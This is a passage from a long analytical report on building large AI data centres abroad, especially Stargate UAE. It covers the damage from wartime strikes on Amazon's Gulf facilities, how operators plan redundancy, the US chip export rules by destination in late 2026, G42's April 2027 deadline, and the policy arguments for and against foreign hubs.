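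Large sites can also make better use of chips for unpopular models, by running several on the same chips instead of reserving chips for each. Nixon and colleagues counted 9,174 models on their platform, many with long gaps between requests. Operators tend to put their largest models in few places. Martin and Dogar found that only three regions of Amazon's service offered Claude Opus 4.1, while many more offered the smaller Haiku.

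### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

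Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate groups of one or more data centres. It had three zones in the UAE and three in Bahrain. A customer who keeps copies in two zones should be able to keep running if one has a fire or power failure. But in the UAE, the damage affected all three zones. At the end of April, Amazon listed 37 services there as disrupted, had stopped billing, and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

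Bahrain fared worse. After one zone was damaged in March, Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did. Disruption to a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

On 15 September, Amazon said that it could not restore resources and data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 but gave no date for the UAE, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026).

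Most customers had recovered by then, from backups or from data they could still reach. Those who lost data for good had no copy outside the affected zone or, in Bahrain, outside the country.

### Spare sites and shared dangers

Zones protect against accidents because accidents usually happen to one building at a time. If each of two zones has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is one in 10,000. Adding a half per cent chance of a war that destroys both raises it to about one in 200, some fifty times higher, and making each building less prone to accidents hardly reduces it. A copy in another country helps much more, but only if the same war doesn't reach it, which is why Bahrain would have been a poor backup for the UAE.

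A developer can keep copies of a model's weights on several continents, and can copy customers' records too if the law allows it. Lost chips are harder to replace, because a backup site needs enough of its own to take over the work.

If the Abu Dhabi site went offline, the woman in Nairobi might not notice. OpenAI could send her question to Europe or the United States, and her answer would start a little later. But that works only if those places have enough spare chips to replace the capacity of a very large site. If the bank had copied its loan records to Abu Dhabi for an agent to use, it would also need another copy somewhere else.

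The cost of spare chips depends on the number of sites. To handle a peak of P after losing any one of n equal sites, the operator must build

total capacity = P × n ÷ (n − 1)

For the 130 racks that India and Brazil share, that gives:

| Number of sites | Racks at each | Total racks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 260 |
| 3 | 65 | 195 |
| 6 | 26 | 156 |

With two sites, full protection requires more than the 180 racks the countries would need separately, so sharing saves nothing. With six, the operator keeps about half of the saving and can still meet demand if one site fails. The calculation assumes that only one site fails at a time, which is a poor assumption if all six are exposed to the same war. An operator could also build less capacity and, in an emergency, postpone batch work or move users to a smaller model.

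Worldwide routing does not guarantee this protection. Microsoft warns that an interruption in the region that first receives a customer's requests affects all of that traffic, even under its standard worldwide option. Customers therefore need a second region that can receive their requests. Amazon's customers in the Gulf may have faced the same problem. Basudan's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock global cross-Region inference for Anthropic’s Claude models* described worldwide routing for customers in the UAE and Bahrain and listed better resilience among its advantages. Their requests could run on chips in other countries but still entered Amazon's system through the local region.

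### Cables

Damage to undersea cables can also slow or stop a hub's service while the data centre runs normally, because nearly all of the hub's customers reach it through those cables. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, cite cable disruptions in the Red Sea as an example of physical damage that affected both the speed and the availability of online services. A data centre that serves its own country is less exposed, because its users can usually reach it over land.

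Text needs very little cable capacity. A million people each receiving 100 tokens a second, at about five bytes a token, would need only 4 gigabits per second before transmission overhead. A modern undersea cable carries thousands of times as much. If a cable were cut, the remaining cables could therefore carry the text easily, and the problems would be longer routes and competition with other rerouted traffic. Voice and especially video need more capacity.

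The number of cables matters less than whether they follow different routes. One incident can cut five cables that run through the same strait. A backup data centre in Europe would likewise do little for Nairobi if traffic between them used the cables that had just failed.

### Breaking up the campus

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

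All of Khazna's data centres in the UAE kept running through the conflict, according to Jasmin. That is encouraging for its existing customers but doesn't show that the campus would be safe. Iran had just struck an American company's facilities, and the campus is a much larger site built for American companies.

Under the revised plan that Reuters' sources described in September, the first phase would go ahead at its current site, with some added protection against air attack, and the rest of the campus would probably be dispersed. For the dispersed sites, officials were considering blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings, backup power and cooling, drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains in the north and north-east. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan,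 or what the changes would cost.

G42 answered that it continually reviews the details. OpenAI reported good progress, but *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, cited a Wall Street Journal report that no lease had been signed for the fifth of the campus OpenAI was expected to take.

Spreading the sites around the UAE would make almost no difference to people using the models. Fujairah, on the east coast, is about 210 km from Abu Dhabi, which adds roughly 2 ms to a round trip. One copy of even a very large model needs a tiny fraction of a 100 MW building, so each site could answer requests without help from the others.

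Smaller sites would reduce the number of spare chips an operator needs, but power and cooling would cost more. Although the chips would use the same total amount of electricity, each site would need its own grid connection, substation and backup supply. If one large site needs ten generators and keeps one spare, five sites that need two generators each must keep five spares for the same protection.

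Every site also has to get rid of its heat, in a country where temperatures can pass 45°C. Khazna used about 305,000 cubic metres of water for cooling in 2025, four-fifths of it drinkable, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE prepares AI data centers for heavy rains, extreme heat* (2026). A recycled-water supply like the one at Khazna's Dubai site would have to be arranged again at each new location. Building underground protects the chips, but the equipment that releases their heat remains exposed.

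Splitting capacity between sites would hurt training most, because chips working on one model constantly exchange results. If two sites training a model with a trillion weights had to swap an update of two bytes per weight after each step, each update would be 2 terabytes and take 16 seconds to send over a link carrying a terabit per second. If the step itself takes ten seconds, the chips could spend most of their time waiting. More fibre would shorten the wait, and developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, though that can make training less effective. An operator could also keep each training run at one site, but the run could then use only that site's chips.

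A hub meant only for inference would therefore lose fairly little by splitting up its campus, while one also meant for training the largest models has a stronger reason to keep its chips together. Splitting the campus would not give either hub much protection in a war that covers the whole country. That would require placing some of the chips abroad, where they would not benefit from the UAE's power supply and fast construction.

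## Which countries and companies may receive American AI chips?

An operator that spreads its chips over several countries has to follow different American rules in each. In December 2026, Nvidia could ship its best chips to Kenya or Japan without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use required one. It needed a licence for Saudi Arabia even if the buyer was American. In the UAE and Malaysia, the requirement depended on the recipient, so a local start-up needed a licence but a large American cloud company did not.

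### How the controls spread beyond China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China. The 2022 test was based on a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia could design chips for China that were nearly as fast but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, roughly a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one.

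The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. Mondaq lists 45 such countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE and the other Gulf monarchies, but not Kenya. The US government feared that chips sold to the Gulf would end up in China.

Under the presumption of approval, most of these countries could expect their applications to be approved, but officials didn't have to decide quickly. *US approves some Nvidia chip sales to UAE* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that officials under President Joe Biden considerably slowed approvals for the Gulf.

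In autumn 2024 BIS offered data centres a way around the wait for individual licences by opening its existing programme for validated end users to them. BIS vets these recipients in advance so that suppliers can ship to them without a new licence each time. To qualify, a data-centre operator had to give details of its security and its customers, and let American officials inspect the site.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

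The Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on three tiers of countries. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips almost freely within that group. China and the other arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out. All other countries, including the UAE, India, Singapore, Israel and Poland, were in the middle tier.

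The rule limited how much computing power a middle-tier country could import. Buyers without special status shared a national allowance of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allowance was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year didn't count towards a country's allowance. The first two Stargate UAE buildings are planned to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, about five times the UAE's allowance.

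Validated end users could receive more chips. An American cloud company with "universal" status could put up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, provided it kept at least half in the United States. To place the 253,000 H100s needed to fill those first two buildings, it would have needed about 3.6 million worldwide (253,000 ÷ 0.07). A company from a middle-tier country could apply for "national" status, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. Under national status, G42 could therefore have filled the first phase but not the full gigawatt.

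None of these limits took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), but BIS stopped enforcing it two days earlier. After that, BIS enforced the licence requirement only for the country groups from 2023.

BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in the same regulation that restricts remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that this removed the tiers, the exceptions built on them, the control on model weights, and the validated end-user programme for data centres. The general validated end-user programme and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips remain in place.

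### The map in December 2026

The table shows when the destination alone requires a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out the review policies for most of the table.

| Destination | Licence needed? | Who is exempt | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries, including Japan, India, Israel and Kenya | No | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar and others in D:1 or D:4 | Yes | No general exemption | Presumption of approval |
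| UAE | Yes | Recipients on an approved list | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes | US-headquartered recipients, if the exporter files monthly reports | Case by case |
| China and Macau | Yes | No general exemption | Case by case for some older chips, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Other D:5 countries, such as Russia and Iran | Yes | No general exemption | Presumption of denial |

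The top row doesn't apply to companies from restricted countries, which have needed a licence wherever they are since November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Separate rules cover particular uses, blacklisted buyers, and data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries.

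The rules for China are less strict than they were in 2023. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case. The applicant has to show that the sale won't reduce the supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips, according to the bureau's *News and Updates*.

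By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved more than 800,000 chips for Chinese companies, out of requests for over 3.4 million. These numbers come from documents that a US House committee released, as summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, which relies on reporting by The New York Times and The Washington Post. Approval doesn't guarantee delivery, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Still, a country's location is a poor guide to how many chips the US government will approve for it.

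### The UAE rule, step by step

Before July 2026, BIS listed the UAE in group D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and group D:4, for concerns about missiles. Being in D:4 was enough to trigger the licence requirement for advanced chips.

On 10 July BIS moved the UAE from both groups into A:5, citing its military ties with the United States and its help in the war against Iran. A:5 status exempts most countries from the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by naming it separately.

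It then exempted recipients on a new approved list. The ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods) and every end user (a party abroad that uses them) must be on the list. The buyer and any middleman needn't be, as a later note on Mondaq points out, so an unlisted distributor in Dubai could buy servers and pass them to G42 without a licence.

The list in the Federal Register has three parts:

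- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but excluding state-owned corporations, government contractors and recipients of government grants.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.
- G42, including its company G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42, which is G42's cloud and AI infrastructure business.

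The Emirati army can receive Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but the state oil company can't. CoreWeave, an American company that mainly rents out AI chips, wasn't on the July list, so it would have needed a licence or its own approval. The approval expressly covers subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but G42's entry doesn't expressly cover subsidiaries or mention Khazna. Khazna may not need approval if it only provides the building, but a chip supplier would want to be sure Khazna is covered before treating it as the consignee.

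G42 and Core42 also received narrower approval than the American companies. Their approval covers only advanced computing items, while the American companies may also use an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to import other controlled goods for their data centres, such as thermal imaging cameras for security. The list sets no limit on how many chips any of these recipients may import.

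Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, has 30 days to decide, and BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. The decision depends on American security and foreign policy interests and on how well the company has complied with export rules. According to a second article in the National Law Review, BIS hasn't explained what an application should contain, which makes it hard for a young company to know how to prove itself. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, isn't on the list, but BIS says it intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX.

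G42 was in a good position to qualify because it had already negotiated its security arrangements with Washington. According to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, said the arrangements include physical protection against diversion and controls on access to the systems, and that the new status wouldn't relax them. The UAE also promised to match its chip imports with investment in the United States. Hawkins described the match as dollar for dollar, and BIS said in July that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments.

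### What happens to G42 on 6 April 2027?

G42 and Core42's place on the list is temporary. The introduction to the July rule gives them 270 days to "become U.S. companies". If they don't, they have to apply for approval like anyone else in the UAE.

Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming a US company means. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that they had never seen such a clause. It could mean registering a company in an American state, which would be cheap and quick but would barely change who controls the chips. It could also mean selling a majority stake to Americans, or putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate American-controlled board. The same rule describes the eight approved American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", so BIS could also expect G42 to move its head office, though it may have used the two phrases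 loosely.

Another difficulty is that the binding text doesn't mention becoming a US company. Under a note to the list, the authorisation expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a literal reading, G42 could become an American company and still drop off the list if BIS did nothing. G42 would be unwise to restructure without first getting a written answer from BIS. If G42 applied for fresh approval instead, it would have to apply by about 2 March to have an answer by the deadline, assuming BIS kept to its own timetable.

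If G42 sold a majority stake to one of the eight approved companies, it would probably become that company's subsidiary and qualify through the buyer's approval. Microsoft already owns a minority stake. According to EnterpriseAM, Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake, but didn't name a possible buyer. G42 has said only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with the rules.

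Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American control would undermine the main selling point of G42's "sovereign AI". G42 sells it to governments that want to keep their data out of other countries' legal reach, but American companies must hand over data under a US warrant even if they store it abroad.

It is also unclear why BIS wrote the clause. EnterpriseAM offers three explanations: BIS may want a checkpoint in case chips leak to China, leverage in wider talks about Emirati investment, or American ownership for its own sake. The Trump administration has taken a stake in Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which makes the third explanation more plausible. An expiry date alone would have been enough for a checkpoint, so the demand about nationality fits the other two explanations better.

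If G42 missed the deadline, it could still get American chips, but it would need licences for them. The note on expiry doesn't require it to give up chips it already has. Under the November rule, BIS presumes that it will approve licences for the UAE, but the Gulf also had a presumption of approval under Biden and still waited a long time.

Only the first fifth of the Stargate UAE cluster is close to finished, so most of the chips would probably arrive after the deadline. If G42 is to own them, a slow licence could delay construction. OpenAI and Oracle are on the list themselves and could take delivery instead, but G42 could then be neither the consignee nor an end user.

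### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Other Gulf states still get their chips through individual approvals, as the UAE did at first. The UAE's first licences under the Trump administration, in autumn 2025, were worth several billion dollars and left G42 out, according to Hawkins. American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, got approval to use the chips there. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had to meet "very strict conditions".

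In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the first large sales to Gulf companies. G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, could each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Officials didn't publish the conditions. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that the wider agreements with both countries included terms against diversion. G42 had earlier promised to divest from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and Humain has said publicly that it won't buy Huawei equipment.

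A GB300 chip performs about 2.5 times as many eight-bit operations per second as an H100, so 35,000 GB300s equal roughly 87,500 H100s, or about a third of what Epoch expects in the first two Stargate buildings. G42 would have needed more approvals to fill those buildings, but the July list removed that need, at least until April. Humain got no such list, and the 2026 rules still require a licence for each Saudi order beyond what BIS has already approved.

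Qatar's approval is much larger. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had approved 300,000 advanced chips, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres in Qatar, and at least 100,000 go to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. QAI's share alone is nearly three times what Humain or G42 got a year earlier, though the chips may differ in type.

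The Qatari split resembles the original plan for the UAE. Hawkins reported that Washington meant to approve up to 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. Qatar's state company gets a larger share, a third or more. In both cases most of the chips would go to American companies, which are directly subject to American law and have a lot to lose in the United States if they break it.

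Israel is easier to supply with American AI chips because it faces no licence requirement. It wasn't on the 2023 list of countries that need licences, and BIS didn't add it in 2026. Nvidia said in November that its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips there by 2030. However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, so chip factories need a licence to supply them with certain advanced chips unless BIS has already approved the designer.

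### Five countries under suspicion

Southeast Asia became a popular place to build data centres partly because most of it was outside the licensing system. BIS closed part of that gap on 19 November 2026 by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

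BIS decides these applications case by case. It considers American security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A company in Kuala Lumpur can improve its own security but can do little about Malaysia's export controls or its cooperation with BIS. It also faces a less favourable review than a company in Riyadh, whose application starts with a presumption of approval.

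Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter files a report by the first business day of the next month. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can therefore track how many chips reach American companies in the five countries. The exemption is broader than the UAE's, which covers only eight American companies. CoreWeave, for example, could receive chips in Malaysia with only a report from the exporter, but would have to apply for approval in Abu Dhabi.

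Goods already on their way when BIS published the rule have 30 days, until 19 December, to arrive under the old terms. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

Singapore had particular reason to be surprised. On 15 November, the day before BIS released the rule, the State Department announced that Singapore and eight other partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration. The others were Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). All nine promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry depends on.

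The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to make technology supply chains more secure. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that the signatories plan to set up working groups and that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to join. It also quoted a person familiar with the text who advised against reading too much into it.

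That advice looks sound for licences. Within about a week of the announcement, Singapore had a new licence requirement, Qatar had 300,000 chips, and the UAE still had its approved list and its April deadline. The pledge doesn't give any signatory a right to chips, but it may help governments investigate smuggling together, and BIS could count such cooperation in Singapore's favour when it reviews an application.

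### One order, three buyers

For example, an order for 200 servers with eight H100s each, to be installed in Abu Dhabi in January 2027, would contain 1,600 chips, or about 25 million TPP. In this example, none of the buyers has Chinese owners or plans to rent computing power to Chinese companies.

Oracle is on the list. The supplier checks that Oracle's local subsidiary is the ultimate consignee and that every end user of the servers is also on the list. It then ships the servers without a licence and keeps its records. If Oracle wanted the servers in Malaysia, the supplier would also have to file a monthly report. If Oracle wanted them in Saudi Arabia, the supplier would need a licence, because being American does not exempt a company there.

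In January, G42 gets the same treatment as Oracle in Abu Dhabi. If the servers were delayed until after 6 April and BIS hadn't renewed G42's approval, the supplier would need a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval. G42's approval also covers only the UAE, so for a data centre in Malaysia the supplier would need a licence even in January, and BIS would review that application case by case.

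The third buyer is a start-up with Emirati founders. Its supplier can apply for a licence with a presumption of approval, or the start-up can ask BIS to add it to the list and should have an answer within 35 days. The list is better for a company that expects to keep buying, but the start-up has no record of compliance to show, and no published guide explains what BIS wants. The start-up can't avoid the problem by having Oracle order the servers for it, because it would still be an end user.

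Under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, this order would have been small enough to fall outside the UAE's national allowance, and the start-up could have received the servers without an individual licence. Oracle and G42 would have run into limits as they expanded. The 2026 rules set no such limits for the large companies on the list but require paperwork from the small buyer. If the start-up moved to Nairobi, its supplier could send the same 200 servers without a licence.

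## Should the United States let large AI data centres be built abroad?

The Trump administration gave two answers in 2026. In July it let G42 and eight American companies import advanced chips into the UAE without licences. In November Trump said American companies that build data centres abroad would pay a heavy tax. There are serious arguments for each position, but several depend on facts that are hard to establish.

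### The official reasons

Trump set out the general policy in an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The companies must name their target countries and explain who would build, own and operate the data centres. The government can help the groups it selects with financing and diplomacy, but they must still follow export controls. The stated aim is to spread American AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

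A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave different reasons for the UAE rule. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military ties, the help against Iran and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. The Federal Register notice adds trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. BIS didn't argue in either document that the UAE would otherwise have bought Chinese chips.

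*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes the change as a reward. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, and after the war began its officials asked the White House directly for better treatment. But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a good ally in a war is different from being able to protect a data centre.

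### Would refused buyers turn to China?

The main strategic argument for selling is that countries denied American chips will buy Chinese ones and build their AI industries around them. The White House made this argument in its AI Action Plan, published on the same day as the executive order. The argument holds only if China has chips to spare and buyers would accept them.

China had few AI chips to spare in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China. Even if each chip had matched an Nvidia H100, the year's output would not have filled the first two Stargate UAE buildings. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast in December 2025 that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per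 cent in 2027.

Chinese companies had also asked to buy more than 3.4 million American chips by May 2026, which suggests that domestic chips did not meet their needs. In November Trump said the United States was "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking" (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*). If that is roughly right, it weakens the case for selling, because few buyers would want Chinese chips that were a decade behind.

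The best reply is that this could change during the life of a hub. Kessler himself warned against a false sense of security, since China was investing heavily in the number and quality of its chips. Buyers also don't need Nvidia's best chips for everything. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, but a slower chip can still run a model that answers questions about bank loans. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, so a refused customer could start by renting Chinese capacity.

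So far, though, Gulf companies have moved away from Huawei. G42 divested from it and Humain promised not to buy its equipment, which suggests that Washington can attach demanding conditions without losing the sale. China is also not the Gulf's only alternative to the United States. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, recently put more money into a Paris data centre whose main customer is the French developer Mistral. Mistral uses Nvidia chips, so this reduces MGX's dependence on American AI companies more than on American hardware.

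The threat of a switch to China therefore looks weak for a gigawatt campus in 2026, but more believable for a small inference site or any site planned for the end of the decade.

### Do American companies keep control?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is deliberately making itself part of America's worldwide computing capacity. On this view, a campus that OpenAI and Oracle operate remains largely under American control. The companies can cut off a customer in seconds, and American courts can punish them if they don't.

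In April 2026 the State Department promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department said G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", the company's system for meeting American security requirements, was already operating.

Just Security argues that the July rule gave much of this control away. Washington had limited Chinese remote access through conditions in export licences, and a company that no longer needs a licence isn't bound by new conditions. BIS has since addressed part of this objection. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that since November, BIS has required a licence for chips going to data centres that supply restricted-country companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power,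 about 760 H100s. But that rule covers only one kind of customer and doesn't replace every security condition that a licence could contain.

The chips themselves can also be smuggled. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thinks the UAE is a likely route. In an August 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she wrote that the UAE has long been a transit point for illicit technology and is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls.

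BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic goods and keeps an export control officer there. But Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported that the administration ignored warnings from the Commerce Department's career staff. Its sources were three former officials and two other people. House members complained in a letter that the department had offered no evidence that the risk of diversion had fallen (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

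Stealing many chips from a campus run by well-known American companies would be difficult, because missing racks would show up in inventories and reduce the available computing power. Small shipments through obscure companies are harder to track. The risk of physical diversion is therefore a stronger reason to check distributors and minor buyers than to refuse the campus.

Theft of model weights is a bigger worry at the campus itself, since a thief needs only a copy of a file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways of stealing weights and concluded that AI companies could not yet stop the most capable state attackers. Most of those methods would also work at a data centre in Virginia, but a foreign hub adds another copy of the file, in a building where another government controls the police and can put pressure on local staff.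 Warren's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence had intercepted communications showing China hoped to steal technology and algorithms through its relationship with G42. A developer could keep its best models out of the hub, but the hub would then be less useful to its customers.

### Is the shortage of power or of chips?

Each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for an American data centre if the shortage is of chips, but it might otherwise have sat in a warehouse if American grids can't supply enough electricity. Supporters of foreign hubs usually assume a shortage of power, while people who worry about losing capacity at home usually assume a shortage of chips.

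There is good evidence that building data centres in the United States has become harder. Voters supported limits on them in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by 20 November 2026, according to figures from the election website Ballotpedia cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). The Senate passed a bill on 19 November to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but it still has to pass the House, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will*.

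The advantage of building in the UAE may still be smaller than it sounds. Using a model, two of the Just Security writers estimate that a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months to connect there before the war, compared with about two years in the United States. They assumed a six-month wartime delay, 10 per cent higher construction costs (excluding computing equipment), and annual war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending. Under those assumptions, an Emirati data centre would probably earn a lower return than an American one.

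That insurance would cost about $190 million a year, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate for a gigawatt. The delay would extend the 22 months to 28. These figures are less informative about very large sites, because a country that can connect 100 MW quickly may still be unable to supply a gigawatt, and Abu Dhabi's main attraction is its promise of several gigawatts.

BIS says supplying the UAE won't harm construction in the United States, partly because of the promised matching investment. Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. The two sites combined are well under half the size of Stargate UAE's first phase, though other Emirati money also counts towards the promise. Investment is also of limited help where the obstacle is a grid connection or local opposition.

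### What do the sales buy?

Supporters say chip sales abroad fund American research and tie partners to American technology. The first claim depends on whether chips are scarce. If Nvidia could sell every chip to an American customer at the same price, sales to the Gulf would add little to its research budget. Those sales bring in extra money when foreign buyers pay more, or when American buyers lack data centres with enough power to run the chips.

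The second claim is stronger. A country that has trained its engineers on Nvidia's software and connected its banks to OpenAI's models would find it expensive to replace them. Soliman calls this "a genuine lock-in effect" and doubts that even a Democratic Congress would reverse the cooperation.

Building large AI data centres abroad also ties the United States to the host country. A government that controls the land, power supply and work permits of a campus worth tens of billions of dollars can ask for favours in return. An article in Just Security predicts that the UAE will gain influence over American AI policy and that other countries in the region will ask for the same terms. It argues that Washington got little for its concessions, with no new Emirati security commitments and no visible change in the UAE's relations with China or Russia.

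The United States has some protection against a host seizing the campus, because chips age. The host could keep using the machines for a few years, but it would lose access to repairs, software and the next generation of hardware. How much that deters a host depends on whether another supplier, such as a Chinese chipmaker, has caught up by then.

### Repression and war

Critics also worry about what the host itself will do with the computing power. The UAE has a record of targeting dissidents. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to install Pegasus, an Israeli spyware, on the phone of the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor. It considered the UAE government the likely culprit. Emirati courts later sent Mansoor to prison.

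A defender of the campus can reply that a smaller one wouldn't prevent surveillance, which needs very little of the campus's capacity. A security service could analyse a great many messages with a few thousand chips and a published model. This is a fair objection to treating 5 GW as the danger, but it is less convincing as a defence of the July rule, which lets Emirati government agencies buy advanced chips directly, without a licence. American operators can refuse to serve a repressive purpose on their own machines, but they couldn't control how the agencies used those chips.

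The strikes on Amazon's data centres in March are evidence of the risk of attack. Just Security reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck one Bahrain site because it helped provide intelligence to the American military, according to EnterpriseAM. American ownership may therefore make a site a more attractive target.

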